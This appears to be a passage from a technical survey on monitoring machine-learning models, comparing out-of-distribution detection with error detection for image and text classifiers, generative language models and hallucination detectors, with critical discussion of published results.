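A lets more errors through because it gives low suspicion to most misrouted ID messages, which are twice as common as OOD messages. At 90% coverage, A accepts 10 OOD messages and 90 misrouted ID messages, while B accepts 25 and 55. A is still the better choice for the bank if an OOD message does more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a misrouted ID message.

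Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best score combines both kinds of information:

s(x) = r(x) + μ g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected error if x is an ID input, and g(x) is the probability density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. When the penalties are known, the weight μ rises with the frequency of OOD inputs and with the penalty for accepting one. The best possible OOD detector uses g alone. In a simulation with one numerical input and three classes, it had an AUROC of 0.88 but left an error rate of 15.7% among accepted ID inputs. Combining r and g cut that error rate to 13.3%. Both methods had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs.

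The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. It has a flaw: an error that the model makes with very high confidence counts heavily, because at low coverage there are few other predictions to dilute it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs. The resulting area is

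AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where acc is the model's accuracy and AUROC_f is the probability that a random error looks more suspicious than a random correct prediction. In the bank example, AUROC_f is 0.66 for A and 0.83 for B, which gives areas of 0.054 and 0.033.

### Does the ranking change on real images?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used AURC to compare methods from several fields. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best or close to best on ordinary test images and under covariate shift. OOD methods were best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

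For example, one classifier sorted CIFAR-100 images into broad groups after training without one type of object from each group. On the withheld types, the MSP had an AURC of 70 (out of 1,000, where lower is better) and Mahalanobis distance had 158. With CIFAR-10 images as new classes, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 219 against 238. Even that comparison favours OOD detectors, because Jaeger and colleagues removed ordinary misclassifications from the new-class tests, so missing them did not worsen a detector's score.

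*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) kept both kinds of error in the test. With ImageNet as ID data and near-OOD images mixed in, the MSP had an AURC of 241, nearest-neighbour distance 261 and energy 356. Using the MSP and Mahalanobis distance together, each with its own threshold, reduced the AURC to 226. With far-OOD images the gain was larger, from 98 to 77. These figures are optimistic because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds in hindsight, so adding a score can never make the result worse. In a smaller test with thresholds chosen beforehand on other data, two scores still did slightly better than either one alone.

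*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassifications. For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the best type of score depended on the network and on how far the inputs were from the training data.

### What a classifier does not learn

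A different criticism is that most OOD detectors are poorly suited even to detecting OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector built on a classifier measures either whether the input's features (its embedding) are atypical or whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from another distribution.

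In a small demonstration, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes. When it was then given images of dogs, their embeddings almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Dogs and cats look different, but the network didn't have to learn that difference to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

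To find out how much information the embeddings contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD embeddings. A real detector has no such examples. They used three OOD datasets and four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and tested the oracle on embeddings it had not seen. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate ID from OOD embeddings. Even with a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these embeddings, which is a little too strong because a non-linear oracle might separate them better.

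Most real detectors also fell well short of the oracle. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose which directions in the embedding to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly for others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. They are ID, but the model is uncertain about them, and uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues' objection to uncertainty scores is weaker when the aim is to catch errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose, because a low MSP on an ambiguous photograph may then be useful. The dogs are a problem both for detecting OOD inputs and for catching errors, because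 the network mislabels them and the detector misses them.

Improving OOD detection can cause errors. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure made most new classes easier to detect but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift.

Poor results can come from a faulty benchmark rather than an unsuitable method. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one detector's AUROC of 0.326 to a benchmark that included a class from the training data among the OOD inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC to 0.911.

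### Why can an OOD input have a high likelihood?

An alternative is a density model, which learns the distribution of the training inputs, p(x), and flags inputs with low likelihood. Li and colleagues argue that likelihood is also the wrong quantity, because the odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

In one example, the input is a single number. ID and OOD values are both normally distributed with variance 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. A density model with the correct ID mean scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes it fit the ID data very poorly, but it then ranks larger values as more unusual, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best possible.

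A high density can also be misleading when inputs consist of many numbers. If each of d numbers is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. Almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d from that point, so an input of all zeros is very unusual despite having the highest likelihood. A monitor could instead flag inputs at an unusual distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues note that choosing distance as the measure is arbitrary. A monitor that checked the average of the d numbers would not flag an input of all zeros.

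Likelihood also depends on how the data are represented. Replacing incomes with their logarithms can change which incomes have the lowest density, but the ratio of the two densities at each income stays the same. Normalizing flows, a type of density model, tend to learn local pixel patterns more than the content of a picture when trained on images, so an unfamiliar object can have a high likelihood if its local patterns are familiar.

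### When do the two aims coincide?

Under semantic shift, OOD inputs come from new classes, so no available label is right and the model gets every one of them wrong. Guérin and colleagues accept this defence of OOD detection, and in their new-class tests every alert from the perfect detector was correct. But even a perfect OOD detector misses errors on familiar inputs, which may be the majority of all errors.

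Another reply is that labels for errors are often unavailable in deployment. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Missing labels make a monitor harder to test but don't prevent it from running. All six monitors in Guérin and colleagues' comparison can be built without examples of the errors they will have to detect. Guérin and colleagues also note that error detection is easy to test on the labelled datasets that researchers already use. A lender facing a new type of applicant has no such dataset, and may only be able to test whether the monitor flags these applicants as new.

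### Which conclusions apply beyond images?

Some of these conclusions follow from the argument itself. A perfect OOD detector accepts every ID input, so it misses every ID error, whether the input is a photograph or a table row. The proof by Franc and colleagues and the difference between a density and a ratio of densities don't depend on the type of data either. As in the dog example, a loan model may make no use of a column that would reveal a new type of applicant if that column doesn't help distinguish the risk classes it was trained on.

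The 93% figure, the changes in ranking on real data, the strong results for the MSP and the gap between detectors and the oracle come only from experiments on images. The sizes of these effects, and perhaps the ranking of the methods, could differ for other kinds of data.

Li and colleagues ran one test on text, using a language model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution pairs, four uncertainty scores also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. The scores therefore missed most of the pairs from the new sources. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so the model could still have labelled the caption pairs correctly.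 Judging the scores as monitors would also require knowing how often the model was wrong.

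## How can a monitor recognise text that a language model was not prepared for?

The uncertainty scores in the MultiNLI test missed most of the text from new sources. Distances between embeddings have often worked better for text classifiers, although results depend on whether the unfamiliar text comes from a new source or only belongs to a new class. Models that write text are harder to monitor because they have no class scores and it is often unclear which data to compare them with.

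### Text classifiers

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the chatbot dataset CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Its 22,500 in-scope queries include requests to transfer money and questions about whether food is still safe to eat. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same way, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. Out-of-scope queries were hard to collect, because only about 69% of the queries workers wrote for prompts designed to produce them were really out of scope.

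Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the in-scope queries and set a threshold on the probability of the predicted intent. The system labelled 96.2% of in-scope queries correctly but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. A system built with the chatbot toolkit Rasa caught the most out-of-scope queries, 66.0%, but its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 90.9%. It had an extra class for out-of-scope queries, trained on 250 examples.

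Many later detectors used distances between embeddings. Lang and colleagues describe several that first fine-tune the model to pull texts of the same class together and push different classes apart, in the hope that unfamiliar texts will fall into the gaps. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested whether this step helps by computing the same distances with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts that a detector using Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID texts.

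| ID texts | OOD texts | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews with the same two labels | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories, same collection | 93.9 | 46.7 |

The pretrained model places each collection of texts in its own cluster, which makes a new collection easy to recognise. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and texts from other collections end up between them. In the last row, the old and new categories overlap almost completely before fine-tuning, and separating the known classes also helps separate the new ones. Nearest-neighbour distance did better on this pair, with an AUROC of 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after.

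The near-perfect results therefore apply only to changes of source. In the third row, rejecting nearly all the short reviews may discard many correct predictions. A bank that wants to catch questions about a product it doesn't sell has a problem closer to the one in the last row.

The pretrained model also can't classify anything by itself. Training only a final layer on top reached at most 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for fine-tuning the whole network. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. With one form of fine-tuning, the AUROC for newsgroup posts against the reasoning test fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

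These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because developers can build classifiers on much larger language models and use other language models to write OOD examples. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did both in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They fine-tuned Llama-2, with 13 billion parameters, to recognise toxic comments. Scores designed for images did badly on this classifier. In detecting school mathematics problems, the MSP had an AUROC of 41% and energy 55%. They then had a larger model write OOD texts and trained the classifier with an extra class for them. With the usual threshold, it let through none of the mathematics problems and 12.7% of the texts from another toxicity dataset.

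The method worked less well when the classes were closer together. For a classifier that detects one category of harmful answers, it let through 56% and 66% of texts from two sets of other harm categories. Training on real examples from those sets reduced these rates only to 22% and 51%. Abbas and colleagues also appear to have trained a separate classifier for each OOD dataset, because the ID accuracy differs between datasets. The results therefore don't show how one classifier would handle a kind of text that nobody had thought to imitate. Their main comparison also leaves out the distance scores that did well on RoBERTa.

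The effect of fine-tuning may have changed too. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists better OOD detection among the possible benefits of fine-tuning a large language model on ID data. The test data have changed less than the models. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (July 2026) still uses CLINC150, along with a dataset of 77 banking intents and another of programming questions.

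### Models that write text

A model that summarises or translates produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The nearest equivalent of the MSP is perplexity, which measures how improbable the output was according to the model itself:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x))

Here x is the input and yₜ is the t-th of T output tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A monitor would treat a high value as a warning.

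Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles from the XSUM dataset. Perplexity separated these articles from Reddit stories with an AUROC of 0.909. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 0.424, worse than chance, because the model's perplexity tended to be lower on these articles than on the BBC's. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can be very probable token by token but is useless as a summary.

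Ren and colleagues proposed using embeddings instead. They average the model's token vectors to get one embedding for the input and another for the output. Because there are no classes, they fit a single normal distribution to the training embeddings and measure the Mahalanobis distance from its centre. For the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, this gave an AUROC of 0.651 with input embeddings and 0.944 with output embeddings.

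They improved the score by subtracting the distance to the centre of a broad sample of web text:

relative distance = M_ID(z) − M_web(z)

The squared Mahalanobis distance is, up to a constant, −2 times the logarithm of a normal density. The relative distance is therefore twice the logarithm of the ratio of the web-text density to the ID-text density, again up to a constant. This ratio resembles the one an ideal OOD detector would use, with web text standing in for the unknown OOD inputs. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC to 0.828 for inputs and 0.958 for outputs. A simple classifier trained to separate XSUM embeddings from web embeddings did better, at 0.997 and 0.989, but it scored other publishers' news and chat transcripts similarly. The relative distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the chats, which is more useful to an operator who still wants summaries of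 other newspapers.

Perplexity remains useful for familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how well each score correlated with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative distance of the outputs. When they mixed in articles, stories and chats from three other datasets, the relative distance had the higher correlation, at 0.385 against 0.300. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave a correlation of 0.415.

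Other scores for classifiers can also be adapted to language models. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each token choice as a classification, although they aim to find wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

### What averaging loses

Averaging a text's token embeddings can remove the difference between ID and OOD texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In an ID text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an OOD text, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so a score that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

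AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a set of weighted averages, a technique known as attention pooling. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Take a vector w with as many entries as a token embedding.
2. For each token embedding zₛ in the text, compute the product wᵀzₛ, which is large when the token points in the direction of w.
3. Turn the products into weights that add up to 1: aₛ = exp(β wᵀzₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β wᵀzᵣ). A larger β gives more weight to the tokens with the largest products.
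4. Compute the weighted average of the products, Σₛ aₛ wᵀzₛ.
5. Do the same for all the tokens in all the training texts together, which gives a reference value.
6. Square the difference between the two values, repeat with other vectors w, and add up the squares.

Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The products for the ID text are 2 and −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average is 1.93. The reference value is also 1.93, so the distance is zero. For the OOD text, both products are 0, so the weighted average is 0 and the squared distance is 1.93² = 3.72. With β = 0, all tokens would have equal weight and the distance would be zero for both texts. If there are as many vectors as embedding dimensions and the texts are equally long, β = 0 gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

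The choice of w matters. With w = (1, 0), the products are 1 and −1 for both texts, and the method fails. AP-OOD therefore learns its vectors from the training texts by minimising

average squared distance − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

The first term favours vectors for which the training texts score close to the reference. The second stops the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. In the toy experiment, Hofmann and colleagues calculated the weights from straight-line distances instead of products, and one learned vector separated the two kinds of text perfectly. The full method can use several vectors to calculate each set of weights.

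They then tested AP-OOD on summarisation, again with XSUM, and on English-to-French translation, with training data from WMT15, a 2015 translation competition. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts let through when the threshold accepted 95% of ID texts. Deep SVDD, one of the older methods, trains a small network to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

| Score | Embeddings or text used | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Summarisation, mean of 4 datasets | Translation, mean of 8 datasets |
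|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Output | 77.8 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| Mahalanobis | Input | 92.2 | 39.7 | 80.5 |
| Deep SVDD | Input | 74.2 | 27.8 | 83.1 |
| AP-OOD | Input | 12.9 | 4.7 | 75.3 |
| AP-OOD | Output | 29.6 | 16.3 | 70.4 |

On summarisation, AP-OOD cut the average to 4.67%, from 27.84% for the best older method. The weighting seems to account for much of the gain, since setting β to 0 in a separate comparison raised the average from 3.96% to 58.64%. Hofmann and colleagues did not train AP-OOD on any OOD texts here, but they still needed some outside data (web text) to choose β and the number of vectors.

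On translation, where the older score was perplexity, the improvement was only from 77.08% to 70.37%. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity does better on translation because a sentence has few good translations, so a spread of probabilities suggests that the model is struggling, whereas an article has many good summaries, so the probabilities are spread out even when nothing is wrong.

This explanation doesn't fit the earlier results well. Ren and colleagues also trained a translation model on WMT15, and perplexity detected texts about information technology with an AUROC of only 0.343, compared with the 0.913 that Hofmann and colleagues report for the same category. Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, which may partly explain the difference. How well perplexity works as a monitor seems to depend on details of the model as well as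 on the task.

Some of the translation tests may also be unreasonable. Ren and colleagues could not reliably recognise legal texts as OOD with any of the scores they tried, perhaps because these texts did not differ much from the training data. About 49% of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in a sample of the training data, the highest share of any test set.

AP-OOD adds little computing time. For a batch of 32 texts, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance. Reading the texts took 28 milliseconds, and writing the summaries took about 35 seconds. When the monitor uses only the input, the system can reject a text before summarising it.

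### What is in-distribution for a model trained on the web?

For a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles, the obvious reference data are those articles. A general-purpose language model first learns from enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then from examples of instructions and good answers, among other things (post-training). A company may then deploy it for one narrow purpose. Each stage suggests a different definition of "in-distribution", and these definitions classify ordinary requests differently. In this invented example, a bank has fine-tuned a model on English customer questions.

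| Request | Compared with pretraining data | Compared with post-training data | Compared with intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for lasagne | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Outside |
| A question about a savings rule introduced last week | New content | Looks familiar | Inside |
| A question in French about an overdraft | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Inside, if the bank serves French speakers |

**Pretraining data** are the most literal choice. Lang and colleagues point out that these data end at a certain date, so new tasks can always appear afterwards. However, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on varied web text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text. The data are also often secret, so nobody outside the company can compute how far a new text is from them.

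Hofmann and colleagues avoided the problem of secret training data by using Pythia-160M, which was trained on a public collection called the Pile. AP-OOD had the best average of the methods they tried, but it still missed 55.8% of OOD texts, compared with 59.3% for perplexity. AP-OOD missed 1.5% of Twitter posts, 40% of articles about long COVID and 91% of companies' annual reports. Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model with broader training data could be harder to monitor in this way.

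Similarity to the pretraining data doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put typing errors in 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Typing errors are common on the web, so the altered questions probably still resembled text in the pretraining data.

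To have inputs that were certainly OOD, Suresh and colleagues also trained a small model on simple stories without typing errors and then added some. They monitored it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Their score for an internal vector x is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

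The first term is the error of the approximation x̂, divided by a typical error s. The second is high when rarely active features (small pᵢ) have a large strength zᵢ. When every word contained an error, the small model's internal values activated nearly 30% more features than for clean text. Llama also activated more features as the number of errors rose. These averages over many texts don't show whether the score can pick out the particular questions a model gets wrong.

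**Post-training data** are a more practical reference, because a company that fine-tunes a model has the examples. Uppaal and colleagues similarly defined in-distribution text by the dataset for the classifier's task and ignored RoBERTa's pretraining. However, a model can often handle requests unlike its fine-tuning examples because of what it learned in pretraining, so an alert about such a request may be false.

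**Intended use** is the easiest to explain to an operator. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* takes this approach by training a small additional model on texts from the permitted domain to learn how the language model's internal values change from layer to layer. It needs no OOD examples or labels. Such a monitor checks whether text falls within the operational design domain, so it would accept the question about last week's savings rule even if the model's answer was out of date.

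For the bank, intended use seems the best basis for refusing requests, and post-training data seems the best basis for choosing which accepted requests to examine more closely. The bank would still need to check the model's answers.

### How much do real prompts change?

Most of the tests so far compare collections that differ in an obvious way, such as news and chat. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people had actually sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their framework, LENS, takes post-training data as the reference. They divided about 479,000 English prompts in three ways:

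- **Time:** 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months. The model learns from earlier periods and answers prompts from a later one.
- **User group:** 8 groups, based on when people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place:** 9 cities, states or regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Pairing these sets gave 192 shifts, of which 64 were by time, 56 by user group and 72 by place. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of the 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

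To measure the effect of a shift, they also trained an "oracle" model on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and an oracle trained on prompts from California would both answer 100 new prompts from California. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. The table also includes MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two sets of texts. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

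| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate over all the shifts was 73%, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer that often. It doesn't measure how much worse the models became or how many of their answers were bad. Two equally good models would win and lose about equally often, so the effect of time was fairly small on average, although it grew with the gap between training and use.

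The size of the shift did not reliably predict the loss in performance. User groups differed less than time periods according to MAUVE, but their loss rate was twice as high. The design of the comparison may partly explain this. In the tests over time, the oracle's training data included the same early periods as the other model's, whereas in the other tests the two models were trained on data from different people or places.

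The very high loss rates should also be read with some caution. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. They kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but near-copies across the two sets could still have given the oracle an advantage. Language may also have contributed, since one of their examples from Paris is in French despite the English filter.

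Perplexity stayed close to its value for random samples under all of these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already enabled the models to predict the new prompts well. A company that monitored only perplexity could therefore miss a change in its users that leaves its model performing noticeably worse than a retrained one would.

MAUVE can reveal such a change, but like other measures of drift it compares whole sets of prompts, here 1,000 from each side. Seegmiller and Preum didn't test a detector for individual prompts on any of the 192 shifts, and the detector experiments described above don't cover changes of user group or place. Their closest test to a shift over time uses articles about long COVID, a subject that barely existed when the Pile's creators assembled it in 2020. LENS would be a good basis for testing detectors on these shifts. Researchers could score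 each prompt with a detector such as AP-OOD and check whether the highest scores fall on the prompts where the oracle gave the better answer.

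## How can a monitor tell that a generated answer is probably wrong?

A language model can give a false answer to an ordinary prompt, and a monitor that only looks for unusual prompts will miss it. Researchers usually call fluent but false output a hallucination. To detect one, a monitor can use the probabilities the model gave its words, compare several answers to the same question, read the model's internal values, ask the model how confident it is, or look the answer up. The AUROCs below measure how well each method separates wrong answers from correct ones.

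### Why can a probable sentence be false?

A false sentence can have a high probability, and so a low perplexity, if most of its wording is routine. Suppose a bank's chatbot writes a 20-token sentence about when a branch opened and gets the year wrong. If the year has a probability of 0.1 and the other 19 tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, the perplexity is only 1.24. A true sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.75, because there were several good ways to phrase it, has a perplexity of 1.33 and looks more suspicious. The wrong year may not even be improbable, since a model tends to repeat mistakes that appear often in its training data.

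Long answers are harder still, because they mix true and false claims. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part to distrust, and one wrong date barely changes a score averaged over several paragraphs. Checking each claim separately is slow, because a single sentence can contain tens of claims (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). A claim can also be false even when every name and date in it is real, because the relationship between them is wrong.

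### Semantic entropy

Some wrong answers are arbitrary: the model gives a different one each time it answers. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these errors confabulations and detect them as follows:

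1. Sample several answers to the same question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers. If the model doesn't reveal these, use the group's share of the samples.
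4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log p.

The invented example below uses shares of ten sampled answers per question. The ten answers to each question are all worded differently, so entropy computed over exact wordings would be log 10 = 2.30 for every question.

| Question to the bank's chatbot | Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a transfer abroad take? | Two working days (10) | 0 | Two working days |
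| When did the Leeds branch open? | 1998 (5), 1989 (3), 2001 (2) | 1.03 | 1998 |
| What does a transfer abroad cost? | £5 (10) | 0 | £8, since last month |

Semantic entropy correctly passes the first answer and flags the second. It misses the third because the model makes the same mistake every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models, without giving the models any documents to consult. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. In one case it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although either answer would have been acceptable.

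The method needs an extra step for long texts. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may continue with the person's family and the other with their profession, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an error. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over these and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

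### What does each signal cost?

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia questions, summaries, mathematics, code and requests to use software tools. The table gives results for six of the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The times come from a separate test on four of the datasets.

| Signal | What the monitor needs | Seconds per 100 answers | Mean AUROC (%) |
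|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 4.5 | 66.4 |
| Stated confidence | One short extra query | 10.9 | 58.0 |
| Self-evaluation | One longer extra query | 173.9 | 67.2 |
| Agreement between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | Five more answers | 444.0 | 69.3 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers and their probabilities | 443.8 | 62.1 |
| Activation classifier (SAPLMA) | Internal values, and labelled answers for training | 4.6 | 74.5 |

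**Token probabilities** take almost no extra computation to obtain if the model's provider reveals them. If it doesn't, an engineer can estimate them by running the answer through a second, open model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the original model's.

**Stated confidence** is a number between 0 and 1 that the model gives when asked how sure it is. It needs no access to the model's internals, but was generally the weakest signal in the table. Its AUROC also varied a lot by task. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it was 83% on trivia and 54% on requests to use tools. Self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer correct or incorrect, was better on average.

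**Sampling methods** are slow because the model has to answer several times. Semantic entropy also did much worse in tests by Li and colleagues than in the 2024 experiments, with average AUROCs between 58% and 62% on four models. They used five samples instead of ten and a different model to compare meanings. Their tasks were also more varied, and two summaries or programs can both be good without implying each other. On trivia alone, semantic entropy reached 71% to 79%. The low averages are a reason to test it on the intended task, but they don't prove the original results wrong.

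**Activation classifiers** learn from examples to predict errors using the model's internal values. SAPLMA was among the best detectors on all four models, with average AUROCs of 73% to 78%. CCS, another method that uses internal values, reached only 57% to 60%.

Even the weaker figures may be too favourable. Li and colleagues used the test data to choose whether high or low values of each score counted as suspicious, and the choice could differ between datasets. This keeps every AUROC at or above 50%, but an operator couldn't make that choice without already knowing which answers were wrong.

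### Flagging errors while the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built an activation classifier for long answers. They first had models answer thousands of questions in detail. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then used web search to label the names, dates, citations and similar details in the answers as supported or unsupported. The classifier learns to predict these labels from the internal vector h of each token:

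p = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here w and b are learned, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The classifier uses values that the model computes anyway, so it can flag a detail almost as soon as the model generates it.

The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

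| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Classifier | Classifier with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers, improve detection but can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues reduced this side effect in Llama 3.1 8B by penalising changes to the model's output. The AUROC stayed at 0.89, and a grading model chose the modified model's answers over the original's 52.8% of the time.

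These results are still too weak for many uses. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details in long factual answers, the best classifier caught 72% of the false ones. An answer with 50 correct details would get about five false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tested the monitor on short questions that the model found difficult, stopping the model whenever a score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the monitor reduced errors meaningfully, it also prevented about half of the correct answers.

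### Checking against documents

A monitor can also check an answer against evidence from outside the model that generated it. Existing systems split the answer into claims, search for relevant documents and use a model to judge whether the documents support each claim. Because the evidence is external, these systems can catch mistakes that the generating model makes consistently. But one claim can require several searches and model calls, so this method is too slow for checking every sentence as it appears.

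Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method, which works in a similar way, on paraphrased Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted errors. The method found 729 of the 904 errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. In a separate check of 50 details from model answers, its labels agreed with a person's 84% of the time. Some mistakes are hard to avoid because a web search can miss the evidence for a true statement, which the method then treats as false.

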